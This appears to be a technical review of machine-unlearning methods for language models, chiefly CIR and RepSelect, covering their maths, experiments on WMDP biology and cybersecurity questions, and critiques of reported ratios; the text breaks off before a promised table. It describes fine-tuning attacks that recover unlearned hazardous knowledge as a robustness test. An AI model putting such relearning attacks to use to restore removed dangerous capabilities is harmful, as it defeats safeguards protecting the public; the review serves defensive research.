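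Benign biology text clearly varies along these directions. In Llama, the first 100 components hold 14.4% of its variance, whereas 100 of the 4,096 available directions would hold about 2.4% if the variance were spread evenly. The main text of *RepSelect* gives 36.4% for the first 50 components, which cannot be right for the same measurement because the first 50 cannot hold more than the first 100. It also gives 14.7% for the first ten, which matches a separate measurement on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, so the paper may have mixed up figures from different models.

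At the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the ten strongest forget components account for nearly equal shares of the variance in the forget set (18.6%), benign biology (18.5%) and WikiText (16.7%), so the model hardly separates these kinds of text there. At layer 9 the shares are 27.7%, 14.7% and 11.5%, which shows more separation by the middle layers. But the measurement has no control with two unrelated benign topics. Activations from any two collections of English text may share a few strong directions, in which case the overlap would be weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in particular.

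### What the ratio means

The top components are the ones most skewed towards the forget set. Their ratio of 4.3 means that they account for about four times as large a share of the variation in forget text as in retain text. In the bottom tier the two shares are almost equal. These ratios are evidence against the conclusion Sondej and colleagues draw from the tiers, that the top components are shared with retain text and the bottom ones are "forget-specific".

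The ratio's decline is also partly automatic, because ranking directions by forget variance puts those with a large numerator first. The shares for each set of texts must add up to 100%, so the ratio has to drop below 1 somewhere. In Llama, the directions beyond the first 400 hold the remaining 35% of the variance in the forget texts but 72% of the variance in the benign retain texts, a ratio of about 0.5.

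The argument against standard unlearning depends instead on the absolute retain variance. Let $F$ be the forget variance along a direction and $R$ the retain variance. An ordinary gradient step changes the weights along that direction roughly in proportion to how strongly forget text activates it. The resulting forgetting is proportional to $F$, and the second-order damage to benign text is proportional to $F\times R$, so the damage per unit of forgetting is proportional to $R$. In Llama, $R$ averages 0.45% per component in the top tier and 0.036% in the bottom tier. An ordinary update therefore does about 13 times as much damage per unit of forgetting along the top components as along the bottom ones.

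However, the conclusion changes if a developer can choose the step size for each direction separately. Within a fixed limit on damage, the forgetting available along a direction grows with $F/R$, the ratio in the table, and the top components have the highest ratio. The Gauss–Newton update adjusts the step for each direction by dividing by the retain variance. The tier table therefore supports taking smaller steps along the top components, but not leaving them out entirely.

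This calculation ignores the output gradients and treats all variation in the forget set as equally worth removing. If the top components mostly carry the general topic, the second assumption overstates the value of removing them. For example, making the model worse at recognising that a text is about viruses does not remove a particular dangerous fact about a virus. The case for collapsing the top components completely therefore depends on what they represent.

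### What the components represent

Sondej and colleagues multiplied individual components by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final hidden vector into a score for each word, and looked at the highest-scoring words. They did this on Llama-3.2-3B rather than the 8-billion-parameter model used for the tier table. Strong components from the biology forget set gave words such as "virus", "RNA", "protein", "infection" and "epidemic". One of these components, at the first layer, had "the", "a" and "in" at one end of the score ranking and words for viruses at the other. For the cybersecurity forget set, the words included "attack", "exploit" and "malicious".

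These topics are broad, and benign biology pages also discuss viruses and infection. The weak components gave unreadable word fragments. Sondej and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence about what those components represent, since a direction may represent something that no single word expresses.

They therefore also listed the forget sentences that score highest on each component. They interpret strong components as capturing general themes and weak ones as capturing narrow technical details. The published lists only partly support this. Some sentences for strong components contain specific dates and figures, while one sentence for a weak component in Qwen3-8B gives only the basic textbook fact that a well-known germ is a bacterium. Each list covers three strong components and one weak one, so the lists serve more as examples than as a test of the claim.

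In a more systematic comparison, Sondej and colleagues measured how strongly forget and retain texts activate the ten strongest and the ten weakest components they analysed, across three models, both subjects and four layers. In all 24 cases, forget text activated the strong components 1.06 to 2.20 times as much as retain text did, but the weak components only 0.33 to 0.88 times as much. The strong components also align at least 22 times more closely than the weak ones do with the difference between the average forget activation and the average retain activation.

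It is therefore wrong to call the weak components "forget-specific", and "low-variance" describes them better. They may still be good places to edit. A single fact about one organism adds little to the variance of the whole collection, so its distinctive part may well lie in these components, along with the distinctive parts of many benign facts. If so, editing there helps because it spreads the change over directions that any one text uses weakly, not because the components are reserved for hazardous knowledge.

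The pattern does not depend much on the method used to find the components. RepSelect computes them from weight gradients rather than activations, and on Llama-3.1-8B the top-50 subspaces from the two methods overlap by 65%. With the gradient-based components, the ratio falls from 3.9 to 1.2 across the tiers. In the attention module of the same layer, it falls from 2.3 to 1.0.

### Where standard updates fall

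Shared directions can only explain the failures of standard methods if those methods actually change the weights along them. Sondej and colleagues projected the updates of GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL onto the first 400 forget components and measured how much of the squared length lay in the first 50. An even spread would put 12.5% there. In Llama-3.2-3B the share was 25–41%, depending on the method and layer. In Qwen3-8B it was 28–36% at the first layer, rose to over 50% in the middle layers, and reached 74–84% at the last. (A simulated attacker's fine-tuning updates are also concentrated in these components, which matters for recovery.)

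This is direct evidence for part of claim (a), that standard updates fall on representations that harmful and benign text share. But the percentages leave out any part of the update beyond the first 400 components. They also exclude RMU, which edits too few layers for a layer-by-layer comparison.

An independent measurement limits this claim. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines gradient ascent on a forget set that mixes memorised facts with text the model has never seen, and estimates how much each contributes to the expected rise in retain loss. The gradients on memorised facts overlapped little with the retain gradient, while those on unseen text overlapped with it broadly and caused most of the rise. This suggests that standard updates can be fairly selective when there is a memorised fact to remove, but become general when there is none.

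The forget set in *RepSelect* may contain some of this second kind of text. It covers 189 biology questions, and in their earlier paper Sondej and Yang dropped 45 of those because Llama-3.1-8B did worse on them than random guessing. Some of the overlap in the standard methods' updates could therefore come from trying to unlearn facts the models never knew.

### Does overlap predict damage?

The gradient and variance comparisons above don't test whether the texts that overlap most with the forget set suffer the most damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives how damage depends on overlap for gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. The excess error on a retained example, compared with retraining without the deleted one, grows with the square of the dot product between the two examples. Halving the dot product should therefore cut the damage to a quarter, and the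 damage should be concentrated on the few retained examples that overlap most with the deleted one.

Experiments on language models support at least the general direction of this prediction. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how far each retain sample lies from the forget set in representation space. It then uses ROUGE-L, which scores how much of their word sequence two texts share, to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning. Answers to samples closer to the forget set changed more. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tests 100 forget sets and also reports that damage falls with distance in every setting.

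In *PreUnlearn*, the size of the damage also depends strongly on the algorithm. Plain gradient ascent, which has no retain term, often causes severe harm. With this method on Llama-3.1-8B, the most damaging forget set did 2.15 times as much harm as the least damaging. Some subjects were also more vulnerable than others. Overlap with the forget set therefore helps predict which benign texts the model will handle worse after unlearning, but it is a poor predictor of how much worse under a given method.

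### Entanglement and recall

Entanglement may also affect how well unlearning removes the forget set itself. Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are harder to forget. They did not look inside the model. They built a graph of the people, places and events in the source texts, and linked two of them if the texts mention them together. One graph covers the Harry Potter books, with 1,296 entities, and another covers US senators from 2000 to 2010, with 1,550. Their main score for a prompt is

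$$\sum_{n}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)},$$

where $n$ runs over the entities the prompt names, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ counts how often it names each, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from that entity to the nearest of a few central ones. A prompt that names one central character and another character two links away scores $1+0.85^2\approx1.72$. Naming more entities always raises the score.

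Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on both subjects. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. They then used two methods to unlearn each subject. WHP, which trains the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retain text made it negative in all eight model-subject pairs, from −0.14 to −0.25.

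Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. This would be the mechanism that Sondej and Yang describe, but *within* the forget set, where it helps forgetting. It doesn't show that benign facts are damaged in the same way. The negative correlations are also weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers.

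The paper also claims causal evidence. For each subject, a language model rewrote 100 low-scoring prompts to raise their scores by adding named entities, and 100 high-scoring prompts to lower their scores by removing them. After gradient ascent with KL, raising the score reduced the share of factual answers from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering it increased the share from 0.37 to 0.62. Both shifts fit the negative correlation, but the starting values do not, because the high-scoring prompts began with far more factual answers than the low-scoring ones.

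The experiment changes how people ask about the knowledge without changing how the model stores it. The rewriting can also change a prompt's content. One prompt that named four students and their hiding place became a sentence about "several students" in "a hidden room", which gives the model fewer clues and may ask for something different. The judging instructions printed in the paper contain only the model's response, without the question or the correct answer, so a true statement about something else could count as factual.

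### Why correlation is not enough

The correlation between overlap and damage has several possible causes, because texts close to the forget set in representation space also tend to share its vocabulary, sentence forms and type of answer. If an unlearning method only made the model less likely to output disease names, performance would drop most on nearby biology texts and hardly at all on distant ones. *PreUnlearn* observed this pattern, but it could appear even if editing the shared directions in the MLP modules caused none of the damage.

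Popularity raises a similar problem for the recall study. Central characters and senators appear in many more training texts than minor ones, so a model may recall facts about them better because it has read those facts more often. In both graphs, facts with more connections also appear more often in training, so the correlation cannot separate their effects on recall.

Showing that sharing causes the damage requires varying how much is shared while keeping the texts, facts and amount of exposure the same. One way is to train models that store the same knowledge with different degrees of entanglement.

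## Collapse of Irrelevant Representations: the method and its experiments

Another way to test whether shared representations cause the damage is to filter them out of the update without otherwise changing the model. Sondej and Yang designed CIR to do this after comparing two ways of filtering the update for the Paris sentence.

### Masking weights, or whole rows and columns

Sondej and Yang computed the update to one weight matrix that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris". They then worked out how much changing each weight would make the model also forget the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris", a wanted effect they call transfer, and how much it would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which is unwanted.

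In practice, a developer does not know which benign facts an update will damage, so the filter could not use the Madrid sentence. Instead, it removed the parts of the update that would disrupt a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome". The remaining disruption of the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the transfer when the filter masked single weights, and 5% as large when it masked whole rows and columns of the matrix.

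The single-weight mask lets harmful changes through wherever the control differs from the real disruption, and the two never match exactly. Rome is only a stand-in for Madrid, and even their overall overlap with Paris differs. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* gives about 75% for Rome, while the CIR paper gives 84% for Madrid. Disruption Masking, which Sondej and colleagues had proposed in *MUDMAN*, is a mask of this kind.

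Rows and columns work better because of how the update is built. For a single token, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ changes in proportion to $g_i a_j$. If the Madrid sentence has activation $\mathbf{a}'$ and output gradient $\mathbf{g}'$, the effect of this change on Madrid's loss is proportional to

$$g_i a_j \, g'_i a'_j = (g_i g'_i)(a_j a'_j).$$

The effect through each weight is therefore a row score times a column score. A typical MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives about 59 million weights but only 18,432 scores. Masking rows and columns thus requires far fewer estimates from the control fact than masking individual weights, and each estimate can be based on thousands of weights.

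A real update sums over many tokens, so it is no longer a single product. But Sondej and colleagues point out in *RepSelect* that most tokens have output gradients near zero, so the sum is still close to low-rank. Plots of the updates show the expected stripes along rows and columns. Deleting a column is equivalent to zeroing one entry of every activation, and deleting a row is equivalent to zeroing one entry of every output gradient. A developer can therefore save memory by filtering these vectors before forming the much larger matrix.

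The 33% and 5% figures come from one matrix and a few sentences about capitals. The control fact follows the same template as the fact it is meant to protect, and a developer removing virology would rarely have such a similar control. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the wanted transfer each mask removes. The comparison illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

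### From deleted entries to projected directions

Because of superposition, deleting whole entries is still too coarse, as a small example shows.

Suppose the shared representation points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the fact-specific representation points along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to it. A forget text with 3 units of the shared representation and 1 unit of the specific one has the activation $(2.6, 1.8)$. A benign text with only the 3 shared units has the activation $(1.8, 2.4)$. An unfiltered update affects the forget text by 10 units and the benign text by 9.

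| Filter | Vector used in the update | Effect on forget text | Effect on benign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 1.8) | 10 | 9 |
| Delete second entry | (2.6, 0) | 6.76 | 4.68 |
| Delete first entry | (0, 1.8) | 3.24 | 4.32 |
| Project out shared direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the second entry still leaves the benign text affected 69% as much as the forget text, and deleting the first makes the ratio worse than using no filter. Only the projection separates the two representations, because neither representation lines up with a single entry. The projection requires knowing the shared direction, but nobody can list a language model's shared directions by hand, so CIR estimates them from the data.

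### The steps of CIR

CIR handles each MLP module separately and goes through the forget set repeatedly, one pass (an epoch) at a time.

1. For each forget text, run the model forwards, then backpropagate the unlearning loss. Store the activations that enter the module and the output gradients that reach it.
2. At the end of the epoch, compute the mean and the top PCs of the stored activations, and do the same for the output gradients. The first epoch only collects vectors and leaves the weights unchanged, since there are no components to collapse yet.
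3. In later epochs, collapse the mean and the top PCs in every new activation and output gradient.
4. Form the weight update from what is left, and apply it.
5. If desired, take a training step on retain text after each forget batch. Recompute the components after each epoch, because they drift as the weights change.

For an activation $\mathbf{a}$, with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and principal components $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_k$ of unit length, the collapse in step 3 is

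$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}\,\boldsymbol{\mu},
\qquad
\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i .$$

The same formula turns $\mathbf{g}$ into $\mathbf{g}_{\text{pure}}$, and the update becomes

$$\Delta W = \sum_t \mathbf{g}_{\text{pure},t}\otimes\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure},t}.$$

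The formula removes the whole part of $\mathbf{a}$ that lies along the mean, instead of subtracting the same average vector from every activation. Principal components describe variation around the mean, so without this step a direction present equally in every text could escape the collapse. If the components are not at right angles to the mean, the second step can put back a little of the part that was removed. Sondej and Yang also rescale each update to a fixed length in their experiments, which steadies the training.

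The method collapses 24 activation principal components (PCs) and 36 gradient PCs, numbers chosen by grid search. Results hardly changed when either number varied between 12 and 48. Removing the first few activation PCs was crucial, and removing only the mean performed poorly.

The variances in *RepSelect* allow a rough estimate of how much 24 components contribute to forgetting and to damage. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, they hold about 26% of the variance in the biology forget set and 7% of the variance in benign biology text. Under the earlier approximation, forgetting along a direction is proportional to its forget variance, and damage is proportional to the forget variance times the retain variance. The 24 components therefore account for about a quarter of an ordinary update's forgetting but three quarters of its damage. After dropping them, the developer needs a step 1.35 times as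 long to forget the same amount. Damage grows with the square of the step, so about half of the original damage remains ($0.26\times1.35^2\approx0.47$). The estimate leaves out the mean and the output gradients, and collapsing those should reduce damage further.

### Common is assumed to mean irrelevant

Sondej and Yang base CIR on the explicit assumption that a representation shared by many training texts is probably irrelevant to the content the model should lose. Any collection of text can be used to find common representations, but they found that the forget set worked best. Using the forget set also saves computation, because the passes that compute the update already produce the vectors needed to find the components.

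As a result, CIR needs no retain text to decide what to spare, unlike A-GEM or GU. The drawback is that "common" here means common among the *hazardous* sentences. If most of them concern viruses, CIR treats the virus theme as irrelevant and edits what distinguishes one sentence from another. This is sensible for a list of separate facts, but it would be a mistake if the shared theme were itself the target, as it may be for tendencies.

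The assumption also does not account for representations that are rare in the forget set but important elsewhere. Unlearning can still change anything outside the collapsed directions, even if benign text depends on it. CIR's only direct protection for these representations is optional retain training.

### The MLP-breaking loss

CIR can filter the updates of any unlearning loss, and Sondej and Yang tried several. The best of those that act on the model's final scores lowered the score of the correct token until it reached zero. This was very good at stopping the model from producing a hazardous answer, but the model could still pick that answer from a list. Losses that disturb the model's internal vectors prevented both producing the answer and picking it, so the final method uses one of these.

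Collapse of Irrelevant Representations starts from the Circuit Breakers loss and makes two changes. The first is to replace cosine similarity with a dot product. Suppose a module's original output is $(1,0)$ and training changes it to $(1,10)$. The cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.1, even though training has left the original content intact and only added a large meaningless vector that the model has to handle. The dot product with the original output stays at 1, so adding that vector doesn't reduce the loss. Training can reduce it only by shrinking the original content. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product caused much less disruption for the same amount of unlearning.

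The other change was to act on the output of the MLP module before it joins the residual stream, which also carries what the attention modules have added. With $\mathbf{h}$ as the module's current output for a token, $\mathbf{h}_0$ as the original model's output, and $\bar n$ as the average length of the original outputs, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}_0)}{\bar n^{2}} .$$

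Dividing by $\bar n^2$ keeps later layers, whose outputs have larger norms, from dominating. While the dot product is positive, the gradient of this term with respect to $\mathbf{h}$ is $\mathbf{h}_0/\bar n^2$, so each step pushes the output in the direction opposite to its original value. The push stops once the two vectors are at right angles. Sondej and Yang exclude the beginning-of-text token because breaking its representation disrupts all texts, including benign ones.

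By itself, this loss targets everything an MLP module contributes on a forget text, including any contribution to grammar, so the method relies on the collapse to keep the general part out of the update.

### Separating the collapse from the new loss

A search for the best layers helps show how much of CIR's success comes from the filter and how much from the new loss. Sondej and Yang ran three versions on the cybersecurity questions without retain training, stopped each when disruption reached 0.5%, and then fine-tuned the model to recover the answers. The table gives accuracy after this fine-tuning, so lower is better.

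| Layers | Circuit-breaking loss | Same loss with collapse | MLP-breaking loss with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% | 37.4% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.2% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

Adding the collapse lowered accuracy at every depth. At layers 6–12, the best range, it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points and the new loss lowered it by a further 6.3, so most of the gain there came from the collapse. The comparison with and without the collapse is better evidence for the argument about general targets than the main comparison with other methods, because the loss, the model and the limit on disruption stay the same.

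At the three deepest ranges, though, the new loss contributed more than the collapse. At layers 24–30, for example, the loss added 10.4 points and the collapse added 5.6. The search also included no runs of the MLP-breaking loss without the collapse, so it doesn't show how well that loss would do alone. Selectivity clearly helps, but a good part of CIR's performance comes from a better choice of what to break.

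Targeting layers 6–12 also saves computation. The loss doesn't depend on later layers, so the forget passes can stop after the first 12 of the model's 32 layers.

### The experiment on hazardous knowledge

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and the short-answer WMDP questions on which the model did no worse than random guessing. There were 144 such questions on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang developed the method on about a fifth of these and kept 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions for the final comparison. The forget set had three short generated sentences per question, and the retain sets were ordinary web pages on biology and computing.

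Sondej and Yang compared CIR with GradDiff and Circuit Breakers. In the main runs, all three methods also included training on retain text, and CIR used the retain penalty from Circuit Breakers. The relearning test measures accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of the fine-tuning. They smoothed the resulting accuracy curve and took its maximum as the attacker's best result.

CIR was allowed to raise WikiText loss by at most 0.1%. Under that limit, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for the baselines to 3% and tuned them again. Even so, they report that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

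Without retain training, CIR did worse but still worked within the 0.1% disruption limit, with post-attack accuracy of 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity. In the layer search, which allowed five times as much disruption, the circuit-breaking loss without the collapse or retain training ended at 55–57% on cybersecurity.

The baselines were also unstable. During one Circuit Breakers run on cybersecurity, the forgetting abruptly reversed, apparently because retain training began to undo it. In case the reversal had put the method at a disadvantage, Sondej and Yang repeated the attack from the point of lowest accuracy, but that version resisted the attack even less. They take the reversal as a sign that the forget and retain terms were pulling the same general representations in opposite directions. This fits their theory, though poorly balanced learning rates for the two terms could cause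 the same reversal.

Every run fitted on one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. The stored activations and gradients took up to 48 GB of system RAM.

| Selected run | CIR | Circuit Breakers | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 min (16 epochs) | 16 min (95 epochs) | 106 min (409 epochs) |
| Cybersecurity | 5 min (10 epochs) | 45 min (161 epochs) | 14 min (31 epochs) |

Excluding evaluation, CIR took 251 seconds for the 112 biology facts and 201 seconds for the 165 cybersecurity facts, or 2.2 and 1.2 seconds per fact. The stopping rule partly explains the gap between CIR and the baselines, since it allowed the baselines to disrupt the model 30 times as much and therefore run for longer.

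### How much better is CIR?

The reported advantage differs between versions of the paper. In the abstract listed by NeurIPS, Sondej and Yang report a drop 30 times larger than that of Circuit Breakers on biology and 6 times larger on cybersecurity. In the longer version, they report drops 80 and 30 times larger, respectively.

Such ratios are unstable because the baseline hardly lowered accuracy. If CIR lowers accuracy by 30 points, it is 30 times better than a baseline that lowers it by 1 point, but 75 times better than one that lowers it by 0.4 points. With four answer options, accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing. A ratio of 80 therefore means that the baseline's drop on biology was less than one point, which could easily change with a different random seed. The ratios show that Circuit Breakers failed to produce lasting forgetting here and that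 CIR produced some, but they are a poor measure of how much hazardous knowledge CIR removed. The accuracies of 51% and 41% are more informative, although they come from the weaker variant.

The claim that CIR disrupts the model 30 times less compares two disruption limits that the researchers chose, rather than the disruption each method needed to reach the same forgetting. The baselines' looser limit should favour them, but it may not help in practice. Sondej and Yang argue from a separate set of 50 runs that attackers can usually reverse whatever a method forgets after disruption begins. CIR also wins the fairer comparison, in which every method had a 0.1% limit and no baseline managed more than a single point.

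The test is small, with about 22 biology questions (a fifth of 112) and, according to the appendix on guessable questions, 28 cybersecurity questions. Using the same questions for all methods removes some of the noise from the comparison, but a few unusual questions could still shift the result by several points.

Sondej and Yang also did little tuning. For each method, they set the retain learning rate by hand and tried five unlearning rates. They note that small changes in these settings can upset the balance between forgetting and retention in GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, while CIR tolerates a wider range. Five runs are therefore more likely to miss the best setting for the baselines than for CIR. Better tuning might raise a baseline's drop from half a point to two or three, which would cut the headline ratio several-fold without changing which method does best.

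Disruption in these comparisons means WikiText loss. An average can hide large drops in single subjects, as it did with RMU. CIR edits the details that distinguish one biological sentence from another, so it could considerably damage benign virology knowledge while the average loss over Wikipedia articles rises by 0.1%.

### Guessable questions and larger forget sets

Some of the accuracy that returned after the attack may not reflect recovered knowledge. On cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy on 21 questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those, compared with 14% of the other 7 questions. One question asks about a software flag called "max_len", and only the correct option mentions maximum length, so a model can pick it without knowing the tool.

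Sondej and Yang suspect that such questions make unlearning look less robust than it is. But the percentages amount to 11 of 21 questions and 1 of 7, which is too few to rule out chance. The researchers looked at answer length only after a language model, given the results, suggested that the correct answers were often the most detailed. Guessability alone also does not explain why accuracy *rises* during the attack, since the same guesses were possible before it. Unlearning may have damaged the ability to use such clues, and fine-tuning on related text may have repaired it. The post-attack score would then reflect the recovery of both a general skill and hazardous facts.

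The score also has a lower limit. Allowing CIR 1% disruption on cybersecurity instead of 0.1% reduced post-attack accuracy very little. Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning continued, because the probability of *generating* the hazardous answer kept falling, but the attack undid the additional part. They are responding to the more obvious explanation that the model was already close to random guessing before the attack, so its accuracy had no room left to fall.

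These results come from one model and fewer than 350 facts. Real protection against biological and cyber misuse would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Removal takes about two seconds per fact, so it would still need little computation. Sondej and Yang see the forget data as the bottleneck, because experts would have to write it and publishing it would be dangerous. They suggest that bodies such as AI safety institutes coordinate the work.

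Small overlaps may also add up. In the comparison of single sentences, even facts on different subjects overlapped with the Paris fact by about 8%. Sondej and Yang calculate that unlearning 100 facts, each with an independent effect of that size, would disrupt an unrelated fact by 800%, though they expect the real figure to be lower because the effects are not independent. The collapse is meant to remove this shared part, but whatever it misses will accumulate in the same way. A test with 112 facts gives little indication of the damage after unlearning 100,000.

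## RepSelect: the later method and its wider tests

In 2026, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi followed CIR with RepSelect. They tested it on three models and five forget sets, two of which contain tendencies instead of facts. The latest version of their paper, accepted to the computational linguistics conference EACL 2027, recommends a different way to find the directions to filter out, which changes part of the original argument.

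### What changed from CIR

Both methods filter common directions out of an unlearning update before applying it. Most of the surrounding procedure is new.

| | CIR | RepSelect (version in the main tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning loss | MLP-breaking loss | Negated cross-entropy |
| Source of the directions | Stored activations and output gradients | Summed weight gradient |
| Number of directions | 24 for activations, 36 for gradients, plus the means | 512 |
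| Filter | Removes each direction completely | Shrinks strong directions more than weak ones |
| Updates | Many, over several passes | One, after a single pass |
| Preparation | None | A temporary adapter brings out the behaviour |
| Retain text | Optional training | None |

Going back to cross-entropy makes RepSelect's results easier to interpret. Part of CIR's success came from its new loss, but RepSelect uses the same forget loss as GradDiff, so a better loss can't explain its advantage over GradDiff. Cross-entropy may have a drawback, though. With losses of this type, Sondej and Yang's models could still pick a hazardous answer from a list, and RepSelect's main score would miss this because it measures only how readily the model produces the answer.

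### The algorithm

A trained model often shows a harmful tendency only after someone fine-tunes it or gives it examples. If the model hardly uses the harmful representations when it processes a forget text, the unlearning gradient may act on benign ones instead. Sondej and colleagues therefore bring out the behaviour before they try to remove it.

1. Attach a LoRA adapter to every MLP matrix and train it for one pass to predict the forget texts *better*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8.
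2. With the adapter active, go through the forget set once and sum the gradients of the negated cross-entropy for each MLP matrix. Leave the weights unchanged during this pass, then discard the adapter.
3. Use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the 512 strongest directions in each summed gradient.
4. Shrink these directions on the input side of the gradient, then on the output side.
5. Multiply the result by a step size $\alpha$ and subtract it from the weights.

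The SVD in step 3 writes the summed gradient as

$$G=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top .$$

Each term pairs an input direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ with an output direction $\mathbf{u}_i$, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ gives its strength. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest of the 512 values. The input side of step 4 is then

$$G' = G-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(G\mathbf{v}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i^\top .$$

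This multiplies the part of $G$ along each $\mathbf{v}_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$. The output side applies the same factor along each $\mathbf{u}_i$.

Suppose there are only three directions, with singular values 10, 5 and 1. The factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

| Strength before | After the input side | After both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input side makes all three directions equally strong, and the output side reverses their original order. The strongest direction's share of the gradient's squared length falls from 79% to about 1%, while the weakest direction's share rises from under 1% to 95%. In a real matrix, directions beyond the top 512 keep their original strength, which is below $\lambda_{\min}$. The final update is therefore strongest around the 512th direction and weaker on either side.

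RepSelect works on the summed gradient, so unlike CIR, it doesn't need to store activations for every token. A developer can also save the filtered update and rescale it until the model reaches a chosen level of disruption, without repeating the training pass. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many parallel MLP blocks, all the blocks in a layer share one SVD.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter lowered the loss on the biology sentences from 3.42 to 2.64 and the loss on a set of sycophantic responses from 2.05 to 1.33. Each change roughly doubles the average probability per token. The adapter also changes what the filter shrinks, since the top-50 gradient subspaces with and without it overlap by only about half. Changing the adapter's random seed had less effect, with the subspaces from two seeds overlapping by at least 90%, and changing its rank to 2 or 32 made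 about as little difference. Tripling the learning rate, however, made the adapter's training diverge.

Taking a single step also avoids a problem the group suspected in its 2025 progress report, that unlearning switches off a capability early. RepSelect computes its whole update before any unlearning has taken place, with the capability deliberately turned up. It could therefore beat baselines that take many steps because of better timing as much as selectivity. Separating the two explanations requires removing the filter and keeping everything else the same.

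### The main comparison

The five forget sets cover hazardous knowledge, ordinary knowledge about people, and two tendencies.

| Forget set | Target | Texts to unlearn | Texts for the attacker | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Hazardous facts | 567 | 282 | 95 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Hazardous facts | 894 | 447 | 149 |
| RWKU | Facts about ten famous people | 801 | 400 | 164 |
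| BeaverTails | Advice on abusing animals | 371 | 371 | 128 |
| Sycophancy | Flattering the user and endorsing their views | 250 | 250 | 200 |

On the WMDP sets, the attacker fine-tunes the model on half of the facts and the test covers the other half, as Roger and Deeb recommend. RWKU is a less clean test of removal because the attacker trains on passages about the same ten people that the test covers, and some of those passages may contain the answers. If a fact returns after the attack, the model may have learned it again.

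Sondej and colleagues ran RepSelect and five baselines (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Each method got 30 tuning trials for each combination of model and forget set, and each trial consisted of an unlearning run and a fine-tuning attack. All methods had to stay within the WikiText KL limit of 0.01, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.4% in the loss. These tests, including those of two reduced versions of RepSelect, took 7,200 runs and 945 GPU-hours.

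To compute the post-attack score, Sondej and colleagues take the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens of each reference answer, then average this over the test items. They report the worst value during ten passes of fine-tuning.

RepSelect lowered this score more than any baseline in every combination. Its drop relative to the original model under the same attack was 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's, with a median of 10. An earlier version of the paper, by Sondej and colleagues for ICML 2026, gave a range of 4 to 50 times. That version covered two forget sets and four models, including Gemma-4-E4B, which the latest version leaves out.

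As with CIR, the ratios are large partly because the baselines achieved so little. On the biology questions, the post-attack score for Llama was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% after NPO and 3.8% after RepSelect. NPO therefore lowered the score by 2 points and RepSelect by 13, a ratio of 6.5. RepSelect's effect is large even without this comparison, since it removed 77% of the original probability.

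Answer probability is a weak test in one respect, because the model sees the correct beginning of the answer before predicting each next token. Sondej and colleagues therefore also let Llama answer the biology questions freely and counted how many words of the reference answer appeared. At the worst point of the attack, the RepSelect model's answers contained 16.9% of those words, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best baseline. RepSelect's drop is 3.7 times the baseline's, a smaller advantage than it had on answer probability. On 57 benign biology passages, the same measure fell only from 31.3% to 30.8% after RepSelect.

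None of the five baselines was designed to withstand relearning. Sondej and colleagues also tested a method that was, a version of NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights slightly towards relearning before each unlearning step. It reached 15.6% on the same biology test, worse than plain NPO. This comparison is less thorough than the main one because the researchers reused NPO's settings and tried only two sizes for that movement.

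General knowledge hardly suffered. The table gives overall MMLU accuracy before and after unlearning.

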